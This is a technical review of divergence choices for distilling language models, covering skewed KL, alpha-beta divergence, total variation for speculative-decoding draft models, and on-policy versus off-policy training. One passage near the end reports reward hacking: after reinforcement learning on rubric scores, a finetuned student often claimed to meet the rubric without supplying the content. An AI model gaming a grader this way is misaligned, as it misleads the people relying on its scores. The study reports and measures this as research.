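$$\mathrm{SKL}_s = \mathrm{KL}\big(p \parallel s\,p + (1-s)\,q\big), \qquad \mathrm{SRKL}_s = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \parallel (1-s)\,p + s\,q\big)$$

With *s* = 0 these are ordinary forward and reverse KL. Any larger *s* limits the penalty for a missing output by capping both measures at ln(1/*s*), which is 2.3 nats at *s* = 0.1. Student B's skewed forward KL is 0.152, compared with 0.082 for student A, so B is still the worse copy, but its divergence is no longer infinite.

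Ko and colleagues distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into the smallest GPT-2 and tested it on five sets of instructions. With *s* = 0.1, skewing raised the average ROUGE-L by 2.7 points for forward KL and 2.4 for reverse KL. Both beat generalised Jensen-Shannon by about 0.8 points. As *s* increased, performance declined mildly for forward KL and more steeply for reverse KL. They attribute the lead over Jensen-Shannon to the fact that its two terms can't both have a light mixture, since a weight of 0.1 in one forces a weight of 0.9 in the other.

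Their account of why skewing helps forward KL is less convincing. They write the gradient as −(*p*/*q*) times the gradient of *q*, and warn that it explodes when *q* is near zero. But a softmax probability changes in proportion to its own size, which cancels the division by *q* and leaves *q* − *p*, which is bounded. They also proved a bound on the error from estimating skewed KL with a limited sample. After adjusting for the smaller gradients, they measured the smallest error at *s* = 0.1, so an explanation based on estimation error fits the results better.

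Skewed KL has stayed in use. *DistiLLM-2* (2025) added a contrastive method to it, and *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) adopted both versions for stability when the teacher and student continue different texts.

### The alpha-beta divergence

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ABKD*, used a family with two parameters:

$$D_{\alpha,\beta}(p \parallel q) = \frac{1}{\alpha\beta}\sum_i\left[\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\,p_i^{\alpha+\beta} + \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\,q_i^{\alpha+\beta} - p_i^{\alpha} q_i^{\beta}\right]$$

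In the limits, (α, β) = (1, 0) gives forward KL and (0, 1) gives reverse KL. Setting both to one half gives four times squared Hellinger. The main term in the push on a token's logit is

$$q_j^{\beta}\;\frac{p_j^{\alpha} - q_j^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

so a larger β concentrates training on tokens to which the student already gives high probability, while a smaller α strengthens the correction of large errors. In forward KL both effects are weak, and in reverse KL both are strong. Wang and colleagues argue that a good loss needs a moderate amount of each, and that a developer should be able to set them separately.

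Student B's dropped token shows how the compromises differ. Let B give it a probability of one in a million where the teacher gives 10%:

| Loss | Upward push on the dropped token's logit, in millionths |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 100,000 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 0.2 and β = 0.7 | 180 |
| Reverse KL | 12 |
| Skewed forward KL, *s* = 0.1 | 8 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 5 |

Jensen-Shannon is only about a quarter the size of KL for similar distributions, so a fair comparison would multiply its push by four, which still leaves it close to reverse KL. Mixing just 10% of the teacher into forward KL's second distribution also brings its push close to reverse KL's. Once the student's probability for a token falls well below *s* (the teacher's share of the mixture) times the teacher's probability, the push shrinks in proportion to the student's remaining probability. Skewed forward KL therefore loses forward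 KL's most useful property, that it keeps pushing dropped tokens back up. Of the three compromises, only the alpha-beta setting falls clearly between forward and reverse KL in this comparison.

On the same GPT-2 pair, Wang and colleagues' loss beat the better of forward and reverse KL on all five test sets, by 0.81 to 3.31 points. A plain weighted sum of the two KLs averaged 17.9, compared with 20.2 for reverse KL alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the sum's poor result to extreme ratios of *p* to *q*, which dominate it. A sum can still work in other conditions. Jin and colleagues improved on-policy training by adding forward KL to reverse KL.

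An alpha-beta divergence is an f-divergence only when α + β = 1, and otherwise the data-processing inequality can fail. For example, when α + β = 0.9, randomly replacing every output with one of two equally likely synonyms raises the divergence by 7%, although the models are no easier to tell apart. However, *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that Pinsker's inequality holds when both parameters are positive and add up to at most 1, so a small divergence still guarantees a small total variation.

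### Three rankings of the same losses

Three groups have now tested these losses on the same pair of GPT-2 models and the same five test sets. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AMiD*, reran the earlier methods, by default training on a mixture of fixed text and stored student responses. Ko and Wang and their colleagues compared losses on fixed text. These are the average ROUGE-L scores:

| Loss | Ko and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Shin and colleagues |
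|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 18.95 | 17.15 | 17.61 |
| Reverse KL | 19.27 | 20.23 | 21.46 |
| Generalised Jensen-Shannon | 20.84 | not tested | 19.77 |
| Skewed forward KL | 21.64 | not tested | 20.80 |
| Skewed reverse KL | 21.68 | not tested | 21.30 |
| Alpha-beta | not tested | 22.19 | 21.76 |

Every compromise beats forward KL in every column. The evidence that they beat reverse KL is much weaker. In Ko and colleagues' runs, both skewed losses beat reverse KL by more than two points, but in the rerun reverse KL scored slightly higher than both and clearly higher than generalised Jensen-Shannon. The alpha-beta divergence's lead over reverse KL shrank from 1.97 points to 0.30.

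Even with the same loss and the same kind of data, results can differ this much between groups. Shin and colleagues' alpha-beta student, trained on fixed text with α = 0.2 and β = 0.7, averaged 19.32, nearly three points below Wang and colleagues' figure. Most of these papers report standard deviations of a few tenths of a point on each test set, but Shin and colleagues got theirs by repeating the evaluation, so those deviations don't show how much a second training run would differ. A one-point lead in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that one compromise is better than another.

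### Smooth early, abrupt at convergence

One might expect a parameter that runs between two extremes to trade variety against precision gradually, and some results with real models fit this pattern. Agarwal and colleagues found that summaries became less diverse as the training objective moved from forward KL through generalised Jensen-Shannon to reverse KL. Wang and colleagues found that raising β lowered both entropy and diversity.

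Zucchet and Linderman tested the idea in their toy language model, which by default has 64 tokens and 2,048 contexts. Early in training, the student's entropy fell smoothly as λ rose, but at convergence it dropped abruptly at a particular λ. A developer who picks λ from a short trial run could therefore get quite a different student after a long run. Where the drop occurs depends on the task, because with a larger λ the task must be harder before the student ends up with more entropy than its teacher.

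The "New York" or "Los Angeles" example shows how the best student can jump from one solution to another as λ changes. The student with the lowest generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence is the forward KL solution for every λ below 0.5 and the reverse KL solution for every λ above it. The forward KL student outputs a mix of the two names half the time, while the reverse KL student always names the same city. At λ = 0.5 the two tie, with a divergence of 0.216. The best student's entropy therefore falls from 1.386 to zero at that point, and no λ makes an intermediate student the best. Near λ = 0.5, both solutions are local minima, so the student's starting point can determine which one it reaches.

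Language models trained for a practical length of time seem to change more smoothly with λ than the toy model does. In Zucchet and Linderman's self-distillation runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, entropy fell gradually as λ rose. In longer runs, entropy changed sharply between λ = 0 and λ = 0.25, but less sharply than in the toy model. They suggest that on-policy data may have made the change less sharp, since runs with different settings see different contexts.

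### Tuning for each task

Critics can object that an adjustable divergence isn't a principle. If the best λ for translation differs from the best λ for maths, the developer is finding both by search rather than deriving them from theory. A larger family also has an unfair advantage in any comparison, because it contains the simpler losses and researchers can report the best setting they found. Shin and colleagues added another parameter that changes how the two distributions mix, and tried seven values. With the alpha-beta loss, the average score ranged from 15.92 to 23.40, compared with 21.76 for no mixing.

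Default settings don't always transfer either. Shin and colleagues tested the mixture from *DistiLLM*, at its recommended weight of 0.1, on two newer pairs of models. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 33.1% to 35.6% for a small Qwen2 student but fell from 24.3% to zero for a Gemma student. In *SelecTKD*, Huang, Song and colleagues question whether the shape of the loss is the main factor, and prefer to choose which tokens the student should learn from.

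The best reply is that a fixed divergence is also a setting, one that someone chose without looking at the task. All f-divergences lead to nearly the same training when the student is close to its teacher. The choice matters when the student can't match the teacher and has to give up either some of the teacher's answers or some of its own accuracy. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the better choice depends on how varied the teacher's answers are, which a developer can measure before training.

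This reply works only if the developer has a reason for the setting beyond its benchmark score. Zucchet and Linderman offer one by recommending that the divergence be used to control entropy. A developer can aim for higher entropy when planning to sample many answers and keep the best, or lower entropy when showing users a single answer. The developer can then adjust λ until the student reaches the desired entropy, checking it late in training because of the possible jump.

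## The case for total variation: let the use decide the measure

In some applications, a developer can work out the effect of the student's errors and choose the divergence that measures it. The clearest case is speculative decoding, in which a small student model drafts text for a large teacher model to speed up generation. The teacher corrects every mistake in the draft, so mistakes only slow generation, by an amount that depends on the total variation between the two models.

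### Accepting and replacing tokens

Loading a language model's weights from memory takes up most of the time needed to generate a token, so checking several tokens in one pass takes little longer than generating one. In speculative decoding, the student (usually called the draft model) generates a few tokens, often seven. The teacher then processes them all in a single pass, which gives the teacher's distribution at every position.

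The software checks the drafted tokens in order and accepts each token *y* with probability min(1, *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the positive part of *p* − *q*, rescaled to sum to one. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the teacher. Each pass of the teacher therefore yields at least one token.

The student proposes *y* with probability *q*(*y*), so the chance that it proposes *y* and the software accepts it is the smaller of *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*). Adding up these chances gives the acceptance rate:

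$$\alpha = \sum_y q(y)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right) = \sum_y \min\big(p(y), q(y)\big) = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

If we take the smaller of the student's and teacher's probabilities for each possible output and add them up, we get one minus the total variation, as in the coupling described earlier. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias derived this identity in 2023.

The same sum shows why the output distribution doesn't change. A token *y* appears as an accepted draft with probability min(*p*(*y*), *q*(*y*)) and as a replacement with probability equal to the teacher's surplus on it. This is because a draft is rejected with probability TV, and the replacement is drawn from the surplus divided by its total, which is also TV, so the two factors cancel. The acceptance and replacement probabilities add up to *p*(*y*).

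In the three-token example, the teacher gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), student A gives (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and student B gives (0.6, 0.4, 0):

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting the first token if drafted | 0.75 | 1 |
| Chance of accepting the second token if drafted | 1 | 0.75 |
| Chance of accepting the third token if drafted | 1 | never drafted |
| Acceptance rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
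| Replacement after a rejection | second token (75%) or third (25%) | third token |
| Tokens per teacher pass, seven-token drafts | 4.2 | 5.7 |

The last row assumes that every position has the same acceptance rate α and that acceptances are independent. The expected number of tokens is then (1 − α⁸)/(1 − α).

Student B is the better draft model, despite its infinite forward KL. It never drafts the third token, but this does little harm because the teacher supplies that token after each rejection, so it still makes up 10% of the output. If B replaced the teacher altogether, the third token would never appear, which could be serious.

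### Where a small student gives ground

Draft models are usually too small to match their teachers, so the choice of divergence matters. *LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov et al., 2026) puts a draft model's typical size at 1% to 5% of the teacher's parameters.

Suppose a student must give the same distribution in three equally common contexts with two possible tokens, and the teacher's probability for the first token is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Minimizing forward KL sets the student's probability to the mean, 0.7, which gives acceptance rates of 80%, 80% and 60%, or 73% on average. Minimizing total variation sets it to the median, 0.9, which matches the teacher exactly in the first two contexts. The software then accepts every draft in those two and 40% in the third, or 80% on average.

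Total variation also works when the student can't propose some tokens. Some draft models save time by using a reduced vocabulary, which makes forward KL infinite. Developers often avoid this by rescaling the teacher's probabilities over the remaining tokens, but that can hide the error, as it did for student B. *SpecOPD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the rescaled match looks perfect but the true acceptance rate is 80%.

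### From DistillSpec to TVP

Early evidence for total variation was discouraging. *DistillSpec* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) distilled T5 models with 3 billion parameters into draft models with 77 million, and also tested a smaller pair of GPT-like models. Across the tasks, distillation made speculative decoding 10% to 45% faster, but no divergence was always best. When the teacher always took its most probable token, Jensen-Shannon was slightly ahead on news summaries and forward KL was best on school maths problems. When the teacher sampled its maths answers at a temperature of 1, reverse KL was best. Total variation was not the best in most settings, although Zhou and colleagues had identified it as the quantity to minimise. They recommended tuning the divergence for each task.

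Results from 2026 are more favourable. *TVP* (Sharma, 2026) compared losses, using the same data and optimiser for each, on a draft model for Qwen3-8B that reads the teacher's internal activations and proposes seven tokens at a time. One set of runs fine-tuned a released draft model for one pass over the data, and the other trained a new one from scratch for five passes. The table gives the average number of tokens per teacher pass over nine benchmarks, at a temperature of 1. TVP, Sharma's own loss, starts close to forward KL and becomes total variation during training.

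| Training loss | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 3.566 | – |
| Cross-entropy on sampled tokens | 4.083 | not reported |
| Forward KL | 4.143 | 4.334 |
| Total variation | 4.415 | 4.465 |
| 90% total variation, 10% forward KL | 4.404 | 4.592 |
| TVP | 4.482 | 4.653 |

In fine-tuning, plain total variation beat forward KL by 6.6%, and none of the previously published losses that Sharma tested beat total variation by more than the measurement noise. With one request at a time, the total-variation student also made generation 2.90 times as fast as the teacher alone, compared with 2.70 times for the forward-KL student. TVP reached 2.94 times, but its difference from total variation was within the noise.

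Results for Qwen3-14B, broken down by the teacher's entropy, show that a student can be closer to its teacher by KL and still be a worse draft model. At 48% of positions, the teacher was almost certain of the next token, with an entropy below 0.05 nats. At those positions, the student trained with forward KL had a lower forward KL than the student trained with total variation (0.46 compared with 0.79), but also a lower acceptance rate (81.9% compared with 87.7%). The forward-KL student did better where the teacher's entropy was high. Above 3 nats, its acceptance rate was 31.2%, compared with 23.9% for the total-variation student, but only 0.1% of positions were that uncertain.

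Two other groups found that plain total variation did worse than forward KL. In *AngelSpec*, a Tencent report, Liu, Cen and colleagues (2026) tested four-token drafts for a small version of the company's architecture. The average was 3.92 tokens per pass with forward KL, 3.80 with cross-entropy and 3.03 with total variation. Samarin and colleagues trained a draft model for Llama 3.1 8B from random weights and, on a set of conversations, measured 3.39 tokens per pass with forward KL and 2.67 with total variation.

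Much of the disagreement probably comes from the starting point, since total variation did best when Sharma fine-tuned a draft model that already worked. But the starting point can't explain all of it, because total variation also beat forward KL when Sharma trained from scratch. Those runs used a different draft architecture and different training settings, so the failures elsewhere may not be inevitable. Even in those runs, adding a little KL helped.

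### Why training often starts from KL

Forward KL is still the usual starting point. vLLM is a widely used open-source system for running language models, and *Loss Functions*, part of its documentation, lists forward KL as the default for training draft models. It also notes that the acceptance rate equals the overlap between the draft and target distributions.

The reason lies in the gradient. Let *U* be the set of tokens to which the student gives less probability than the teacher does, and let *b* be the student's total probability for that set. The derivative of total variation with respect to a token's logit is

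$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{TV}}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} -\,q_j(1-b) & \text{if } j \in U \\ \;\;\,q_j\, b & \text{if } q_j > p_j \end{cases}$$

The gradient of total variation with respect to a token's logit is proportional to the student's probability for that token. A newly initialised student with a vocabulary of 100,000 gives each token a probability of about 0.00001. If the teacher is nearly certain of one token, the gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of about 0.00001 under total variation and almost 1 under forward KL. Apart from the student's probabilities, the total variation gradient depends only on which model gives each token more probability, not on how large the gap is.

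Student B has the same problem if it gives its third token a probability of one in a million. Restoring that token would raise the acceptance rate from 90% to 100%, but the gradient pushing its probability up is only about 0.000001, weaker than under any of the losses compared earlier. Common optimisers can partly make up for gradients that are small everywhere, but they can't easily fix the imbalance between contexts, because the contexts where the student is furthest off still contribute the least to each update.

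Several losses therefore use KL, or something like it, until the student is close enough for total variation to work. Samarin and colleagues mix the two:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q), \qquad \lambda = e^{-3\alpha}$$

The weight on KL, λ, is 1 when there is no overlap, which makes the loss pure KL, and 0.09 when the acceptance rate is 0.8. Across six teachers of 8 billion to 685 billion parameters, this mixture produced 3.5% to 8.2% more tokens per pass than forward KL at temperature 1.

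They also tried −ln α, where α is the acceptance rate. Its gradient is the total variation gradient divided by α. For the newly initialised student, α is about 0.00001, so the division brings the gradient's size back to almost 1. *AngelSpec* started with this loss and then switched to one based on the total variation at all four draft positions. That gave 3.96 tokens per pass, almost a full token more than plain total variation, but barely more than the 3.95 it got without switching.

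Sharma's TVP makes the change gradually, using

$$D_\beta(p,q) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i\left[1 - \min\!\left(1, \frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

At β = 1, this is total variation. As β approaches 0, it becomes forward KL without the negative terms, which is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the tokens that get less probability from the student than from the teacher. Each version is an f-divergence. The upward push on a token to which the student gives almost no probability is about *p*^(1−β) *q*^β. For B's third token, that is 0.1 at β = 0, about 0.0003 at β = 0.5 and 0.000001 at β = 1.

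Training raises β steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 80% of the run. Reversing the schedule reduced performance by 8.3%. Keeping β at 0 throughout gave 4.120 tokens per pass in fine-tuning, slightly below forward KL. Developers can still skip the schedule and lose little. In the runs from scratch, the fixed 90/10 mixture achieved about two-thirds of TVP's gain over plain total variation.

The intended use is therefore a better guide to scoring a finished draft model than to training one. Total variation is the right score at each position, but a student far from its teacher may need training with a different loss to reach a low total variation.

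### Several tokens in a row

The identity applies to one position with the preceding text fixed. A draft has several positions, and a rejection discards every drafted token after it, so the quantity that matters is the expected number of tokens accepted before the first rejection. This equals the chance of accepting the first token, plus the chance of accepting the first two, plus the chance of accepting the first three, and so on through the draft.

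Multiplying the overlaps at successive positions generally only approximates the chance that all the draft tokens are accepted, because which token the software accepts affects how well the models agree on the next one. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026), *AngelSpec* and *SpecOPD* all use this shortcut to train draft models.

*SpecOPD* gives a counterexample with two possible first tokens. The student's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and the teacher's are (0.1, 0.9), so the overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. After the first option the two models agree perfectly on the next token, and after the second they don't overlap at all. The true chance of accepting both tokens is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.1.

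The shortcut instead averages the second overlap over tokens sampled from the student, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Multiplying by the first overlap gives 0.18, nearly twice the true value. This is too high because the student drafts the first option 90% of the time, but the software rejects most of those drafts, so only half of the accepted tokens are the first option. Sampling from the teacher instead gives an average of 0.1 and a product of 0.02, a fifth of the true value.

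*REAL Loss* (Tian, 2026) corrects the error by sampling text from the teacher and weighting each token by min(1, *q*/*p*). In the counterexample, the teacher samples the first option 10% of the time and that option gets a weight of 1, while the second option contributes nothing, so the estimate averages 0.1. Tian also constructs a case in which the true expected length rises while the product estimate falls, so training on the product would make the draft model worse.

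In practice the bias seems to cost little. Tian trained draft models from scratch for a Qwen3.6 teacher with 35 billion parameters, using seven-token drafts:

| Training loss | Tokens per teacher pass |
|---|---|
| Exact expected length, with cross-entropy | 4.792 |
| Total variation at each position, with cross-entropy | 4.740 |
| Product of overlaps, with cross-entropy | 4.715 |
| Cross-entropy alone | 4.668 |
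| Exact expected length alone | 4.624 |

The exact loss beat the product by 1.6% and separate total variation by 1.1%. Without cross-entropy, the exact loss did worse than cross-entropy alone. Sharma likewise found that optimising the expected length directly was 1.9% worse than plain total variation in fine-tuning and 9.5% worse from scratch. Early in training, the software rarely accepts the first few tokens, so later positions get almost no training signal. For example, with an overlap of 0.1 at each position, the first three tokens are all accepted in only one draft in a thousand, and the fourth token counts only in those drafts.

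### Other ways of decoding

The identity also assumes that the software samples from both models. Under greedy decoding, the software accepts a drafted token only if it is the teacher's most probable one. Acceptance then depends on whether the models agree on the top token, which total variation predicts only imperfectly. Consistent with this, the advantage of the KL and total variation mixture over forward KL fell to between 0.5% and 1.8% under greedy decoding in Samarin and colleagues' tests.

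The ranking also changed with temperature. Tian's exact loss ranked first in the table at a temperature of 1, the setting used to generate its training text. At 0.5, separate total variation was marginally ahead, with 5.002 tokens per pass compared with 4.993.

A good draft model may not work well on its own. Zhou and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how much distillation improved a student's own answers and how much it improved speculative decoding. Developers may therefore need to train separate students for the two uses.

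## Whether the divergence or the training data decides the result

Distilling a model requires choosing a divergence and the contexts in which to apply it, and researchers disagree about which choice affects the student more. Those who emphasize the divergence argue that a small student will inevitably make some errors, and the divergence determines which ones training penalizes most. The opposing argument is that no divergence can correct a student in contexts that training never reaches. Recent experiments that vary the two independently suggest that the divergence has the larger effect on the student's entropy, while the contexts can have the larger effect on its accuracy.

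### How the two choices became tied together

For whole responses, the chain rule implies that forward KL is averaged over contexts sampled from the teacher, and reverse KL over contexts sampled from the student. Many comparisons of the two directions, including Gu and colleagues' tests of MiniLLM and Wen and colleagues' experiments on four text tasks, therefore also compared off-policy with on-policy training.

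A token-level loss leaves both choices open, and Zhao and colleagues matched each of the four combinations to an established way of training:

| | Teacher's contexts | Student's contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | finetuning on the teacher's responses | DAgger, in which a learner acts and an expert labels every situation it reaches |
| Reverse KL | offline reinforcement learning from a fixed collection | standard on-policy distillation |

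### Near a perfect match

When the student is already very close to the teacher, the choice among most f-divergences stops mattering. To see why, write each ratio of teacher to student probability as 1 + ε, so that ε*ᵢ* = (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)/*qᵢ*. If *f* is smooth at 1, then for small ε

$$f(1+\varepsilon_i) \approx f(1) + f'(1)\,\varepsilon_i + \tfrac12 f''(1)\,\varepsilon_i^2$$

The divergence is the average of this under the student's probabilities. The first term is zero by definition. The second averages to zero because *qᵢ*ε*ᵢ* is *pᵢ* − *qᵢ*, and both sets of probabilities sum to one. Only the third remains:

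$$D_f(p \parallel q) \approx \frac{f''(1)}{2} \sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i}$$

The sum is the same for every smooth *f*, so the divergences differ only by the constant factor *f*″(1). This is 1 for KL in either direction, 1/4 for Jensen-Shannon and squared Hellinger, and λ(1 − λ) for generalised Jensen-Shannon. The factor changes the gradient's size but not its direction, and Adam, the usual optimiser, is almost unaffected by the scale of the loss.

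Suppose a student must use the same distribution over two tokens in three equally common contexts. If the teacher's probabilities for the first token are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.53, minimizing either forward or reverse KL gives a student probability of 0.510. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, minimizing forward KL gives 0.70 and minimizing reverse KL gives 0.77.

Total variation is an exception because its *f* has a corner at 1 and therefore no second derivative there. Minimizing it leads the student to the median, which is 0.50 in the first case, even though the teacher's three distributions are so similar. Halving every gap between the models halves total variation but divides the smooth divergences by about four. The gradient of total variation stays about the same size as the student approaches the teacher, then changes sign when the student's probability passes the teacher's.

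Zucchet and Linderman stress that the equivalence requires the ratio of teacher to student probability to be close to 1 for every token, which is a much stricter condition than a small average KL. Suppose the teacher gives a token probability 0.001, the student gives it 0.000001, and their probabilities for all other tokens are proportional. The forward KL is only 0.006, but its gradient pushes that token's logit up more than 140 times as hard as the gradient of reverse KL does.

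The choice of divergence can matter when the student can't represent the teacher's distributions or starts far from them. Otherwise, a difference between two students trained with smooth divergences must come from something else, such as the contexts they were trained on.

### Entropy on maths problems

Zucchet and Linderman used maths problems to distil Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters into a base model with 0.6 billion. For each teacher, they tried forward and reverse KL on the teacher's stored solutions and on new solutions from the student, making twelve runs. They then measured the student's entropy on its own solutions to problems from MATH500, a competition maths benchmark.

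Forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both kinds of context. On-policy contexts gave higher entropy than off-policy ones, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. The low entropy of standard on-policy distillation therefore comes from reverse KL, and the on-policy contexts slightly counteract this effect. The teacher's size barely mattered, perhaps because Qwen's developers had distilled all three teachers from the same larger models.

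Each setting had only one run. Zucchet and Linderman also dropped any solution without a final answer in its first 4,096 tokens, so the stored solutions left out roughly a third of what the teacher wrote. The off-policy contexts therefore favoured problems that the teacher solved concisely, which may explain some of the difference between the two sources.

These runs don't show how the four combinations rank by accuracy. All twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3% on MATH500 when tested at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 42.9% before training. Zucchet and Linderman also hadn't tuned any setting for accuracy.

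### Accuracy on maths problems

Zhao and colleagues had tried the same four combinations in May 2026, with the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter teachers and the same student. They also varied whether they trained on 128 or 4,096 tokens of each response. They tested the students on four maths benchmarks, sampling three or five answers to each question. The table averages over the benchmarks and both teachers. "Solved" is the share of questions the student answered correctly at least once, known as Pass@k.

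| Contexts and loss | 128 tokens: accuracy | 128 tokens: solved | 4,096 tokens: accuracy | 4,096 tokens: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's, forward KL | 29.2% | 46.2% | 35.8% | 50.9% |
| Student's, reverse KL | 34.5% | 47.9% | 36.5% | 48.7% |
| Teacher's, forward KL | 30.7% | 46.4% | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| Teacher's, reverse KL | 32.8% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 46.5% |

With short training responses, the divergence mattered more. Reverse KL raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, while the two sources of contexts tied. They tied because using the student's own contexts raised accuracy by 1.7 points with reverse KL but lowered it by 1.6 with forward KL.

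With long responses, training on the student's own contexts added 3.5 points, while reverse KL added only 1.2. A likely reason is that the student's contexts have little chance to become different from the teacher's in 128 tokens, but can be very different after a few thousand.

Reverse KL had no such advantage in the share of questions solved at least once. On this measure, reverse KL scored about the same as forward KL after short training and 1.4 points lower after long training. Training on the student's own contexts improved the share at both training lengths.

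Students trained for a long time with reverse KL also rarely stopped writing. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher and on-policy contexts, the reverse-KL student averaged 8,166 tokens per answer on school maths problems, just under the limit of 8,192, while the forward-KL student averaged 582. Forward KL didn't always keep answers short, since its student averaged 3,095 tokens with the larger teacher. Still, the reverse-KL student would need far more compute to use, for a small gain in accuracy.

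On-policy contexts also require more computation, since the student has to write new responses throughout training. With stored responses, a developer can compute the teacher's probabilities once and reuse them. When Zhao and colleagues compared 128-token reverse-KL runs by total computation instead of by number of updates, the off-policy student reached 38% to 40% on MATH500 with much less computation than the on-policy one.

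Both studies find that the divergence affects entropy more than the contexts do, but they are not independent confirmation, because Zucchet and Linderman copied most of their settings from Zhao and colleagues, including the student, the training problems and the low-precision arithmetic. Neither study shows whether the result holds for another model family or outside maths.

### Reinforcement learning afterwards

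Developers often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, and the best student before that stage isn't always the best afterward. Zhao and colleagues continued training their students with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. With the smaller teacher, long responses and on-policy contexts, the reverse-KL student fell from about 45% to about 36% on MATH500, while the forward-KL student rose from about 40% to about 45%.

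They attribute the reversal to the reverse-KL student's low entropy, which left reinforcement learning few alternatives to choose from.

The forward-KL student's five-point gain may overstate what it learned. In the separate test at a temperature of 0.6, these two students scored 46.4% and 47.4% before reinforcement learning, so much of the initial five-point gap probably came from how the researchers sampled the answers. Reinforcement learning may have helped the forward-KL student partly by making its outputs less random. The fall from 45% to 36% is harder to dismiss. In another pair of runs, with the larger teacher and short responses, the reverse-KL student started ahead, but both finished near 36%.

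Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, kept forward KL and changed the training data. They worked on health and science questions, for which a rubric lists weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A large teacher saw the rubric but the student didn't. One group of students learned by finetuning on the teacher's answers, and the other by on-policy distillation. Both groups then went through reinforcement learning on rubric scores. The table gives scores before and after that stage:

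| Student and benchmark | Finetuning first | On-policy distillation first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HealthBench | 0.527, then 0.612 | 0.495, then 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ResearchQA | 0.540, then 0.743 | 0.594, then 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RubricHub Science | 0.606, then 0.682 | 0.642, then 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench | 0.513, then 0.607 | 0.582, then 0.673 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ResearchQA | 0.598, then 0.721 | 0.614, then 0.797 |
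| Qwen2.5-7B, RubricHub Science | 0.682, then 0.815 | 0.705, then 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench | 0.471, then 0.526 | 0.501, then 0.634 |

The students that began with on-policy distillation finished ahead in all seven comparisons. By these figures, reinforcement learning raised their scores more than the other students' scores in four comparisons. In the other three, they started ahead and kept part of their lead.

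Finetuning on a teacher's answers is a sampled form of forward KL, so the direction of KL can't explain these results. Besides training on different contexts, the on-policy students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 256 most likely tokens, while the finetuned students learned from only one sampled token at each position. The teacher's answers were also sampled with a cutoff that removed less likely tokens, so the finetuning data was less varied than the teacher's full distribution.

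The finetuned students had much lower entropy than the on-policy student, so Wang and colleagues tested whether this explained their lower reward after reinforcement learning. They raised the teacher's temperature to 1.2 and loosened its sampling cutoff to get more varied answers. Finetuning on these answers raised the student's entropy, though not to the on-policy student's level. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, this student's average reward was 0.709, compared with 0.711 for ordinary finetuning and 0.776 for the on-policy student, so the extra entropy alone brought no early benefit.

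The first stage also affected how students exploited the rubric. After 600 steps on RubricHub Science, a keyword filter flagged 75.2% of the finetuned student's answers and 1.7% of the on-policy student's. Many of the finetuned student's flagged answers included a claim to meet the rubric but lacked the required content. Stricter regrading lowered the finetuned student's score from 0.830 to 0.404, but the on-policy student's only from 0.894 to 0.889.

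Wang and colleagues also report that forward KL beat reverse KL during on-policy distillation, but that test says little about reverse KL. Their reverse-KL loss used an estimate called *k*₃, which for a token sampled from the student is

$$k_3 = \frac{p}{q} - 1 - \ln\frac{p}{q}$$

The single-token estimate averages to the reverse KL, but it was differentiated directly, with the sampled token treated as fixed, which gives (1 − *p*/*q*) times the gradient of ln *q*. Averaged over the student's tokens, the first term vanishes and the second is −Σ*p*∇ln *q*, the gradient of *forward* KL. The experiment was therefore closer to comparing forward KL on 256 tokens with a noisy estimate of forward KL from a single token.

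### Keeping only the sign

*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* kept the student's contexts but replaced the usual log-ratio reward with +1 if the teacher gave the token more probability than the student did and −1 if it gave less. Across five maths pairs and two coding pairs of models, the average score with this sign reward stayed within one point of reverse KL's. One 4-billion-parameter student rose from 42.0% on maths to 64.1% with reverse KL and 65.1% with the sign reward.

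This replaces one f-divergence with another. Averaged over the student's tokens, the update is

$$\sum_i q_i\,\mathrm{sign}(p_i-q_i)\,\nabla \ln q_i = \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(p_i-q_i)\,\nabla q_i = -2\,\nabla\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

so the student is descending the gradient of total variation. The experiment is still good evidence that the divergence sometimes matters little. It used favourable conditions, though. Some of the teachers were versions of the student after reinforcement learning, so the student had the capacity to match them. For the 4-billion-parameter maths pair, the two models' probabilities were within a factor of about 2.2 on over 90% of tokens.

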